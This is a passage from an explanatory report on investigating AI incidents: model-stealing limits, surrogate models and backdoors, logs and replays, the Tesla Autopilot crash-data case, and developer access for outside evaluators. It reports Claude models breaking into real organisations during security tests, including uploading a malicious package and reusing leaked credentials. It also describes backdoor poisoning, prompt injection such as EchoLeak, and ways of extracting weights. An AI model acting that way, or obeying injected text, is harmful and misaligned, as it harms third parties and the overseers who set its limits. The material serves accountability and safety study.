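The last layer holds only a small share of a model's weights (131 million in the LLaMA example, about 2% of the total). Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the earlier layers, because those don't act on the scores through a simple multiplication. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) goes slightly further. If the layer beneath the last one passes its information through a narrow bottleneck, the pattern of the scores can reveal the bottleneck's width, but this doesn't recover that layer's weights.

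The width is mainly useful to an investigator for ruling out models. If a company says its product runs a particular open-weight model with a width of 4,096 and the scores indicate 2,048, either the claim is wrong or someone has altered the model's structure. A matching width is weak evidence for the claim, since unrelated models often have the same width. A provider can also fake a larger width by adding random numbers to the hidden vector. Carlini and colleagues made a model with a width of 768 appear to have a width of 1,024 this way. Neither the width nor the last layer would normally show whether a model has a backdoor.

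### What interfaces expose now

The work on OpenAI's models relied on an interface that showed the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the score of chosen tokens. Each feature has legitimate uses, but together they made the method about ten times cheaper. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive.

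Providers still differ in whether they return log probabilities and for how many tokens. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues checked OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from more than 60 providers, and found that 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach returned log probabilities. Azure and Fireworks returned them for the top 5 tokens, xAI for the top 8, and the others for the top 20. In a 2026 test by Wu and colleagues, three of the seven DeepSeek endpoints returned them.

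Five to twenty token probabilities are enough to detect a change in a model, but recovering its width requires scores for more tokens than that width, which is usually in the thousands. The restrictions can also affect harmless monitoring. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter, which made one-token checks impossible there.

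### Studying a stand-in

An investigator who can't examine the original model can train a surrogate to imitate its answers and examine that instead. This gives them white-box access only to the surrogate, and what they conclude about it applies to the original only if the two models are alike in the relevant respect.

Carlini and colleagues distinguish between copies of a model that do about as well as the original on some task and copies that give nearly the same output for every input. An investigator usually needs the second kind, but the methods that produce it work only on small, simple networks. Models that do equally well on one task can still differ greatly. When Zhang and colleagues found that a reseller's "GPT-4o mini" resembled the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, they compared Qwen with the real GPT-4o mini. On difficult science questions, Qwen scored 42.9% and GPT-4o mini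 44.6%, but on competition mathematics, Qwen scored 3.3% and GPT-4o mini 14.4%.

Backdoors are especially hard to find with a surrogate model. Suppose the car maker has two sign classifiers that give the same answers to every photograph without a yellow sticker, but one of them reads any sign with the sticker as "speed limit". An investigator who trains a surrogate on the answers to ordinary photographs gets the same training data from both classifiers, so the surrogate can't reflect the difference. Even the best white-box detector would probably find no backdoor in it. In practice, planting a backdoor can slightly change a model's ordinary answers, but there is no particular reason to expect a surrogate trained on those answers to learn the trigger.

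Collecting more ordinary answers doesn't solve this unless some of them happen to contain the trigger. The investigator could add suspicious inputs to the training data, such as the photograph from the crash, but if they already have the input that set off the backdoor, they can test it on the original model. Without it, they face the same enormous number of possible triggers as any other black-box tester.

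An explanation of a surrogate may also not apply to the original model. Models with identical outputs have identical gradients, but models with nearly identical outputs can have very different gradients. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to a model's output changes the output by at most 0.001 but changes the gradient by up to 10. A surrogate can therefore closely match the original's probabilities while a gradient-based method attributes its predictions to different pixels.

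### How uncertain are findings from a surrogate?

An investigator can estimate how often the surrogate and the original disagree on ordinary inputs. Suppose they compare the two on n new queries, chosen at random, and find no disagreements. If the true rate of disagreement were d, the chance of this result would be:

(1 − d)^n

If two models disagree on 0.1% of queries, the chance of seeing no disagreements in 3,000 random queries is about 5%. An investigator who sees none can say with 95% confidence that the models disagree on less than 0.1% of queries of that kind.

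This gives almost no information about a backdoor. If one ordinary query in a million contains the trigger, the chance that at least one of the 3,000 queries contains it is about 0.3%. A surrogate that missed the backdoor could still agree with the original on 99.9999% of ordinary queries.

A court would need to know how likely it is that a particular finding, such as "the model has no backdoor" or "the sticker caused the label", is wrong about the original model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list this as an open problem and give no estimates. They rate the regulator's surrogate-based conclusion in the financial case as low-confidence because it can't distinguish a fault in the model from one in the text the model received.

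Surrogates are more useful for suggesting what to try on the hosted model. If a gradient search on the surrogate finds a phrase that makes it recommend the fraudulent product, the investigator can send the same phrase to the hosted model. If the hosted model also recommends the product, the result is direct evidence about that model, even if the surrogate is a poor copy. If the search finds nothing, the hosted model may still have the flaw.

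## What can logs and other records show when the model is out of reach?

Logs and other records can show what an AI system received, what it did and in what order. If they are complete enough, an investigator can rerun the recorded situation and rule out some causes outside the model. Records rarely show why the model responded as it did, and many of the most useful ones exist only if somebody was keeping them before the incident.

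### One incident, several possible causes

The financial firm's assistant, the hypothetical case from Dehghantanha and Homayoun, consists of more than a language model. The firm added a system prompt, a store of documents for the assistant to look up, the clients' past conversations, and a tool that makes transactions after checking them against the firm's policies. A fault in any of these parts could have contributed to the fraudulent recommendations or the unauthorised transaction. The paper lists five possible causes:

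- **Poisoned fine-tuning data:** someone slipped in training examples that taught the model to favour the product.
- **A corrupted document:** someone planted or edited an entry in the document store.
- **Injected instructions:** a text that the assistant read, such as an email, contained commands, and the assistant followed them.
- **A model update:** the developer released a new version that behaves differently.
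- **Weak tool permissions:** the transaction tool allowed something it should have blocked.

There may also have been no attack, since a model that works as intended can still give harmful advice. More than one cause may apply. For example, weak permissions could explain the transaction but not the weeks of slanted advice before it.

The table shows what each party can do in the paper's version of events.

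| | Developer | Firm | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects | Weights, fine-tuning data, training settings | Logs, prompts, client history, documents, records of tool use and policy checks | Reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over |
| Preserves | Signed copies of the weights and data | A frozen copy of the document store, records with hashes and timestamps | Transcripts and reported version names |
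| Concludes | Poisoned examples caused the steering | The suspicious document alone doesn't reproduce the steering, and the policy checks ran as configured | The harmful advice was systematic, but its source is unclear |
| Confidence | High | Medium | Low |

The firm's findings don't rule out a problem with its policy checks. Even if the checks ran as configured, the firm may have configured them too loosely. The developer's finding is also uncertain, because methods for tracing behaviour to training examples are approximate in large models, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out. It is more believable here because the developer traced the fault to its own training data. If the developer had blamed the firm's documents, the finding would deserve more scrutiny, since outsiders couldn't repeat the analysis.

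In its final report, the firm gives a low rating even to the behaviour that outsiders observed, because the model has since changed. This seems too cautious, since authentic transcripts are good evidence that the assistant gave the advice, even if nobody can reproduce it. The change of model mainly weakens claims about the cause.

The confidence ratings are Dehghantanha and Homayoun's judgements about an invented case, not measured error rates. They call their procedure "not a validated standard" and haven't tested it on a set of real investigations.

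### Which evidence disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers follow an order of volatility, which means they first collect the evidence that will disappear soonest. For example, they copy a computer's memory before its disk. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems.

| Evidence | When an investigator can get it |
|---|---|
| 1. Memory of the AI chip, including activations | Usually only if someone set up recording in advance |
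| 2. The assembled context, meaning the full text the model received | Only if someone logged or intercepted it |
| 3. Network traffic and tool requests in transit | Only if someone was capturing them |
| 4. Working memory of the programs that run the model or agent | While they are running |
| 5. Logs of requests and responses | If logging was on and nobody has deleted the logs |
| 6. The document store | At any time, but its contents change |
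| 7. Saved records of the agent's actions, and its memory files | If the agent's software keeps them |
| 8. Weights | At any time, for whoever holds them |
| 9. Training data and its history | At any time, for whoever holds them |

Their main observation is that the developer usually holds the durable evidence at the bottom of the table, while the evidence at the top, some of which the firm could have captured, exists only if someone was already recording it.

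The most important record for the firm is the assembled context. The firm's document store shows which documents existed, but not which ones the software passed to the model in a particular conversation. If the firm logged only the clients' messages and the assistant's answers, an instruction injected through an email may have left no trace.

Logs also expire. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic also let approved customers arrange for nothing to be stored by default. If the steering began six weeks before the firm noticed it, the developer's records of the first 12 days would already be gone under 30-day retention. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely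 or more serious, such as when a model helps with financial decisions. Laws can also require companies to keep logs.

Preserving a record also means being able to show later that nobody has altered it. Investigators normally compute a hash of each file when they collect it, store a copy that nobody can change, and keep a record of everyone who handles it, called the chain of custody. These steps work well for weights and finished logs, which don't change by themselves. But a document store or an agent's memory keeps changing, so hashing a copy proves only what was there when the copy was made. If the firm makes the copy a week after the transaction, an attacker has had a week to restore the original document.

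### What an AI agent leaves on a disk

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, tested what investigators can recover from OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. OpenClaw runs on the user's computer, sends requests to a language model, and can run commands, send emails and edit files. They installed the assistant on a virtual machine, carried out one action at a time, and copied the disk after each. By comparing successive copies, they could see which files each action had created or changed.

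| Question | What they could recover | What was missing or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| What did the user ask? | Messages with timestamps, attached files, and the sender's identity on some channels | |
| What did the agent do? | Each tool request with its result, and logs of scheduled tasks | Some records of helper agents, which the software may delete after about an hour |
| How had the user set it up? | Current settings and several older backups | A reliable record of which tools the model could use at a given time |
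| What information did it have? | Memory files, and file contents that appear in the transcript | The exact context, and edits the user made outside the agent |
| Why did it act? | Whatever reasoning the model's provider returned | The full reasoning, for providers that return only summaries |

The session transcripts were the most informative source. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames its transcript, so an investigator can still read it. The software deletes the separate runtime log files once they are more than 24 hours old. If an investigator gets both in time, a tool request that appears in the log but not in the transcript may mean someone edited the transcript.

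The labels in these records can mislead. OpenClaw can start a helper agent and give it a task, and the helper's transcript labels that task as a message from a "user". An investigator who reads only that file could blame a person for something the main agent decided to do. The transcript may also contain reasoning and tool results that the person never saw on screen, which matters when judging what they knew.

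OpenClaw is a favourable case because so many of its records are on the user's computer. An earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's software for building groups of agents, recovered no structured record of tool use. Gruber and Hilgert say this was partly because AutoGen had dropped its runtime logging and partly because the researchers hadn't looked for such records. Gruber and Hilgert's own tests covered only files on disk, on one operating system, and didn't measure how long the evidence survives in normal use.

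Ezell and colleagues ran no recovery experiment. They worked out which records an investigator would need to test each kind of cause, and who might have them:

- **System causes** include training data, the system prompt and the code that connects the model to its tools. Testing them takes the developer's documentation and its logs of changes, among other records.
- **Contextual causes** include an unclear task, a faulty tool or a malicious web page. The user's prompts, the text the agent read and the tool's records can reveal these.
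- **Cognitive errors** are mistakes such as overlooking an input or misunderstanding it. Evidence of these comes mainly from the model's written reasoning and its actions.

They applied the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private information. The public reports showed that its filters had failed, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request or had identified it as malicious and obeyed it anyway. Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning to find out. Even then, the reasoning might leave out what influenced the model, as it often did in the tests with planted hints.

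### Rerunning the recorded situation

An investigator who has the full context can test what caused a bad recommendation by rerunning the model. The firm would give the model exactly what it received before the recommendation, check whether it makes the same one, then change one element and try again. The firm should use the recorded tool results instead of calling live services, and disconnect the transaction tool so that the test can't move a client's money. If the assistant took many steps, each rerun should start just before the step in question. Otherwise the model may call a different tool early on, and the firm will have no recorded result to give it.

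Suppose the assistant recommends the fraudulent product in 14 of 20 reruns of the original context, but in only 2 of 20 without the suspicious document. If the document made no difference, a gap this large would appear only about once in 4,000 such experiments. Removing the client's past conversations instead gives 13 of 20, and the difference from 14 could easily be chance. So the document matters, and there is no sign that the past conversations do.

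Rerunning an agent once may not reproduce what it did originally. When Gruber and Hilgert asked the agent OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file that it checks regularly, even though they had fixed everything they could control. They identify three reasons: the model chooses its words partly at random, the software assembles a slightly different context each time, and outside services give different responses. Saving the assembled context and the tool results removes the last two sources of variation, but not the randomness in the model's word choice.

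If each rerun has a 30% chance of producing the bad recommendation, nine reruns give a 96% chance of seeing it at least once. If the chance is 1%, it takes 299 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A rare failure may therefore not reappear in a small test, even if the firm has recorded everything correctly.

The five suspected causes differ in how well the firm can test them.

| Suspected cause | What the firm can change | What it can learn |
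|---|---|---|
| Corrupted document | Remove the document or restore an older version | Whether the behaviour depends on it |
| Injected instructions | Delete them from the message or tool result | Whether the behaviour depends on them |
| Weak tool permissions | Send the recorded transaction to a test copy of the tool | Whether the checks allow it, without using the model at all |
| Model update | Use the earlier version, if the developer still offers it | Whether the two versions behave differently |
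| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Nothing | Very little, because only the developer can compare models trained with and without the examples |

Even a clear result can mislead the firm about the cause. If poisoned training data planted a backdoor and the document contains its trigger, removing the document stops the bad recommendations. The firm would then blame the document, although the same document might not affect a clean model. Schneider and Breitinger suggest comparing the suspect model's reactions with those of other models. If several unrelated models also recommend the product when given the same context, the context is probably enough to explain the behaviour. If only the firm's model does, the firm has a reason to ask the developer for the weights and training data.

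In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's account, the document alone doesn't reproduce the steering, so it can't be the complete explanation. But it would also be a mistake to rule out any effect, because the document could still have contributed in combination with a client's history. To test that, the firm has to remove the document from the full context as well as try it alone. It may also have to remove several documents together, because if either of two is enough to cause the behaviour, removing just one won't stop it.

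If the steering continues after the firm has removed every suspicious text, the cause is probably in the model or the system prompt. The firm can rewrite the system prompt and test again. But it can't tell poisoned data from an accidental flaw in the model, because both would produce the same results in a replay.

All of this assumes that the firm can still reach the version that gave the advice. Ezell and colleagues say that rebuilding an incident requires the same model version and settings, including the temperature. Without version attestation, the firm may not know whether it has them. Reproducing the steering on a newer version is still useful, because it shows that the current model has the problem. A failure to reproduce it is less useful, since the developer may have fixed the fault, the recorded context may be incomplete, or the firm may have run too few tests.

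### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22. Her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, survived with severe injuries. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla.

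After the crash, the car's Autopilot computer packed its data into one file, called a collision snapshot, and sent it to Tesla. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's servers confirmed the file had arrived, and that the car then marked its own copy for deletion. This is standard for Teslas, but it left the company with the only easily accessible copy.

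*Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes what followed. The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023, and Tesla maintained that it had never received the complete snapshot. In August 2024, the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them since the crash. After a joint inspection that October, the plaintiffs' experts recovered the complete snapshot from the Autopilot computer and found that the car had sent it to Tesla. Tesla then admitted that the data had been on its servers all along.

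Thadani and Siddiqui report that a hacker known as greentheonly found the data within minutes in a forensic copy of the computer's contents. The files were still there because data marked for deletion stays in storage until something else overwrites it. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), which is based on the trial transcripts, adds that the plaintiffs' forensic engineer, Alan Moore, found the snapshot's name, its hash and its address on Tesla's server.

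The recovery could easily have failed. In June 2019, a police investigator had taken the computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that statement after finding evidence against it. Moore explained that switching on the Autopilot computer starts automatic processes, such as software updates, that can put deleted data at risk. When Tesla proposed switching it on again in 2024, greentheonly objected for the same reason.

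Tesla said it had searched its indexes under the car's identifiers and found nothing. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that the company had withheld the data on purpose or tried to destroy it, though Electrek accuses it of deliberate concealment. She refused to decide the case against Tesla over the missing file, but ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs because it had negligently failed to find it.

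At the 2025 trial, the jury saw a video that greentheonly had made from the data. The car detected a vehicle at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, or roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before reaching them at 62 miles per hour. The video also showed the car planning a path straight through the parked SUV. Electrek reports that, according to the data, Autopilot was steering, a map label marked the area as restricted for automatic steering, and there was no record of an alert telling McGee to take over.

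Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the recovered data showed McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, while the plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed that the car had failed to warn him. The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages.

It isn't clear how much the dispute over the missing data influenced the jury. Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that evidence about its handling of the data had prejudiced the jurors. It also noted that the judge had ruled this conduct too remote from the injuries to justify punitive damages. An unnamed person familiar with the case told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a "significant impact" on the verdict. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the appeals court in July to overturn it, and the group's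 page on the appeal, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the case as pending.

The snapshot recorded the crash but didn't include a copy of the model. It could show what the car detected and where it planned to go, but not what in the model led it to plan a path through an SUV it had detected. This record was enough for the plaintiffs' argument that Tesla should have warned the driver or restricted where Autopilot worked. Greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened access to its crash data, and that he couldn't extract such data from a similar crash today.

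## What do developers let outside investigators examine?

Some leading developers let a few outside evaluators read internal documents and transcripts, interview staff and test unreleased models. The developer decides who gets access and what they may study, and can usually remove material from their reports. The evaluators have worked mostly from text rather than the model's activations. Several methods would let them run white-box tests without copying the weights, but each requires them to trust someone.

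### The bugs behind Claude's bad answers

In August 2025, some users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had started giving worse answers, while others saw nothing wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traced the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

| Bug | Began | Models affected | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
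| A wrong setting on one type of chip made very unlikely tokens probable | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not given |
| New code triggered a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token | 25 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not given |

The first bug spread when Anthropic made a routine change to how it divided traffic among its servers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, its programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The second bug could put a Thai or Chinese word in the middle of an English answer. The third bug depended on details such as which operations had run just before it, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

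A customer could have saved the bad answers, and regular statistical checks might have shown that something had changed, but neither would have shown whether the cause was a routing mistake or a compressed model. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand. They also can't check the percentages, which come from the company's own records. They can partly check the compiler bug, because Anthropic showed code that reproduces it. Someone with the same chips could confirm that the operation goes wrong, but not that it went wrong on Claude's servers. Attesting the weights wouldn't have exposed the second or third bug, because both were in the software that runs the model.

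Even with full access, Anthropic needed more than a month to find the causes. Its quality tests missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users hadn't reported. On 12 September, 38 days after the first bug appeared, Anthropic told users on a status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes.

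### Claude's break-ins during security tests

On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began searching its test transcripts for signs that its models had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. In each incident, the company had asked Claude to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and had told it that it had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude attacked real organisations:

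- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it within about an hour. One leaked a security company's credentials, which Claude then used to get further into that company's systems.
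- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application.

The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. If they kept good logs, they could have worked out when somebody got in and what was taken, and the security company could have examined the package that its scanner installed. But they probably couldn't have discovered that the intruder was a language model taking a test, or what its instructions were.

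In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude kept writing that the systems it attacked were simulated. In September, after a longer study, Anthropic concluded instead that the models had, to varying degrees, explained away evidence that their targets were real and recklessly pursued their task. It found no sign that they had tried to hide what they did. The table shows its main evidence on Mythos 5, the case that worried it most.

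| Evidence | What Anthropic found | What an outsider would need to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | The model clearly recognised evidence of the real internet in only three cases, or 1% of its actions | The transcript, which Anthropic published |
| Follow-up questions inserted into the transcript | It admitted possible harm in 13% of answers, or 27% if told that the answer was private | The same model, without its cyber safeguards |
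| Replays with edited evidence | Signs of a real target changed what it wrote much more than what it did | The same model, without its cyber safeguards |
| Activations | Weak signs that it was sometimes less certain than it wrote | Access to activations |

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. So the model could recognise the evidence, but it hardly ever did during the incident.

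In the replays, Mythos 5's stated belief also had little effect on its actions. Adding realistic details just before it committed to uploading the package raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it carried on stayed at about 45%. It abandoned the original upload route only when a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs. These results don't fit well with July's explanation that Claude attacked because it thought nothing was real. But each replay started partway through the attack, so the model may have been continuing what it had already begun.

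Anthropic used two tools to read activations. Natural language autoencoders turn an activation into a short text, and the other tool compares an activation with the average one preceding a given word. The company trusts these results less than the model's written reasoning and follow-up answers, which researchers have more experience interpreting, so internal access supported the conclusion but wasn't decisive. Anthropic also searched its training data and past training runs for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause.

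Anyone can read the published transcript and judge whether the model ignored obvious evidence. Repeating the replays is harder, because an ordinary customer who tried would probably be stopped. Anthropic found that the safeguards on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three attacks. In July, the company said it couldn't yet publish the other transcripts because it had to protect the organisations affected.

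Outsiders also can't confirm that there were only a few incidents. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some from runs with internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap, and a fourth incident, while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs such as public internet addresses and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude, whose review found nothing of similar severity. Nobody reviewed the other 98%, so any incident the software overlooked there would have been missed.

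Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. It gives METR at least eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and interviews in which employees may share confidential information.

### Why developers limit access

Theft is an obvious reason to keep the weights away from outsiders, since anyone with a copy can run the model and train away its safeguards. The controlled interface that Casper and colleagues describe removes the need for a copy, but it needs limits on what it returns. Suppose it lets a tester record all the numbers entering and leaving a layer that multiplies them by a matrix of weights, W. If 4,096 numbers enter the layer, then 4,096 sufficiently varied recordings are enough to work out every weight:

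W = Y × X⁻¹

With enough recordings of the inputs and outputs of a model's linear layers, a tester could calculate those layers' weights, so a developer has good reason to refuse unlimited recordings. It has much less reason to refuse a tester who wants only a probe's score for each conversation. A model with 400 billion weights takes up 400 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so copying it through one megabyte of results a day would take about 1,100 years.

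Trade secrets are harder to protect this way, because the finding itself may be the secret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that these details could help its competitors make faster progress. One answer is to show investigators everything and restrict only what they publish. METR was still able to share its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence, so readers know where they have to rely on METR's judgement.

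User privacy is a reason to withhold conversations, and protecting it slowed even Anthropic's own engineers during a bug hunt in 2025, but it doesn't justify withholding everything. An injured user can agree to share their own conversation, and security tests like the ones in July needn't involve customers. For investigations that do need many users' conversations, Anthropic describes hardware that lets encrypted data be read only inside servers verified as trustworthy. An investigator's program could perhaps search conversations there without anyone reading them.

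A developer may also fear that an investigator's findings will be used as evidence in a lawsuit. The organisations that Claude broke into, for example, could use a finding of recklessness against Anthropic. A confidentiality agreement can protect technical details, but it gives less protection against a damaging conclusion. Failing to produce evidence has legal risks too. Tesla had to pay the plaintiffs' costs after it failed to produce crash data.

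### What evaluators have seen

METR (2025) reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would sabotage its work. METR read the unredacted version and judged that the redactions in the public one were justified on balance. Anthropic also gave METR a draft of its internal review, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees. METR (2025) also assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release.

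Two METR investigations in 2026 went further. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. The other assessed how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that assessment's staffing and length.

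| | OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Anthropic, August to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Three people, six days on site | Equal to about 2.5 full-time people, more than 11 weeks |
| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents | Internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use |
| Contact with staff | Staff answered questions and collected data | About 15 interviews |
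| Payment | None, but about $400,000 of free model use | None, but free model use |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove non-public information | Anthropic could remove non-public information |

OpenAI first offered the team two days of access, then invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and found it incomplete. The raw chains of thought were valuable because OpenAI shows customers at most a summary, but the company allowed only 30 direct quotations from them. It also excluded earlier incidents during training, its own investigation and its planned fixes from the review. The permitted material was too much for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

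METR admits that concern about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future influenced how it drafted and redacted its report, but it stands by its conclusions. Unlike a court-appointed expert, an investigator who needs the company's permission to return has a reason to soften criticism.

Some reviews involve much less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single internal report, and Anthropic had the right to block its publication. Anthropic made no redactions. Such cases are encouraging, but readers can't tell from published reviews how often a company uses a veto, because a blocked review may never appear.

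METR has published criticism under these arrangements. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

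According to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a summary by backlist on a link-sharing site, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see their chains of thought. Each company could approve which non-public evidence appeared in METR's report. In October 2026, METR reported that two researchers had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents.

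Government testers sometimes get versions of a model that customers can't. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes tests in which the UK's AISI ran Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards and deliberately gave it internet access. On 4 August, AISI reported that the model had taken unauthorised actions online. A tester limited to the released product might not have seen these actions, because the safeguards could have blocked them.

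None of these arrangements gives investigators the access that Anthropic's own staff had when they studied Mythos 5. The OpenAI investigators, for instance, worked mainly from text.

### Proposals for levels of access

METR has set out what it thinks an investigator needs after a serious incident. According to The Decoder, the list includes running every model involved, seeing complete transcripts or test environments, interviewing staff, and using AI classifiers to search the training data for similar behaviour. For a more thorough investigation, METR would also want experiments that remove part of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. These would require retraining at least part of the model, so they would probably be the most expensive item.

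At present, each investigator negotiates separately. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that providers have no standard way to disclose evidence to outsiders. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels that an evaluator could report along with its findings:

- **AL1:** black-box access and minimal information
- **AL2:** grey-box access and substantial information
- **AL3:** white-box access and comprehensive information

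A reader who sees "AL1" would know that a clean result is based only on queries. But no label would show that the OpenAI investigators had only six days on site, though they had extensive information about the incident. An investigator could also have AL3 access to the wrong version of a model, and the label wouldn't show that either.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The lowest level is a time-limited audit, and the highest is continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. White-box access isn't enough for the highest level if the developer can choose which records to hand over.

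On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate". OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the agreement sets no deadlines.

### Testing a model without taking its weights

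Suppose the regulator in the financial case has a probe that might detect whether the assistant had identified the product as fraudulent, but the developer won't share the weights. The regulator has four ways around this, which offer different guarantees.

| Method | What it can establish | What the regulator must still trust | Cost | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised work on site | The results of tests the regulator carries out in person | That the developer supplied the right model and complete records | Days to months of staff time | Unreleased leading models, mainly through transcripts |
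| Remote execution | The results of the regulator's own code | That the developer ran that code on the right model | Ordinary computing, plus security checks | No fixed limit |
| Secure hardware | Which software, and potentially which weights, the chip loaded | The chip maker and the physical security of the server | Less than 7% slower for most requests | 70 billion parameters |
| Cryptographic proof | That a particular model produced a particular reply | That it is the right model and that the proof software is sound | About 72 times the computing | 400 billion parameters |

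On site, the regulator's staff could run the probe on the developer's computers and leave with only the scores. They can also question the engineers and change the test when something unexpected turns up. But being on site doesn't prove that the records are complete. METR's team at OpenAI noticed gaps and got more data; a less experienced team might have missed them.

Remote execution lets the regulator avoid travelling by sending the developer code that feeds the original conversation to the model, applies the probe and returns a score. The developer checks that the code isn't a disguised way to copy the weights. Model size doesn't prevent this, because Anthropic's own researchers already read activations from Mythos 5. The problem for the regulator is that a dishonest developer could run the code on a repaired model or make up the score.

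With secure hardware, the chip signs a hash of what it loaded. If the hash covers the regulator's code and the weights, the regulator can check that neither has changed, while the chip keeps the weights hidden. The chip can also hide the test questions from the developer. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) measured how much this protection slows ordinary answers from models of up to 70 billion parameters. A probe adds little computation, but a gradient search might add more.

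The weak point of hardware attestation is physical access. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that companies can already use attestation, but that the guarantee for NVIDIA's H100 chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks. The developer under investigation may well control the building where the server is kept, though this matters less if a neutral company runs the server.

A cryptographic proof does not rely on the chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short piece of data that fixes the weights without revealing them. It can then prove that the committed model generated each reply. Until recently, this was far too slow for large models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported in February that proving an answer still took thousands of times longer than generating it.

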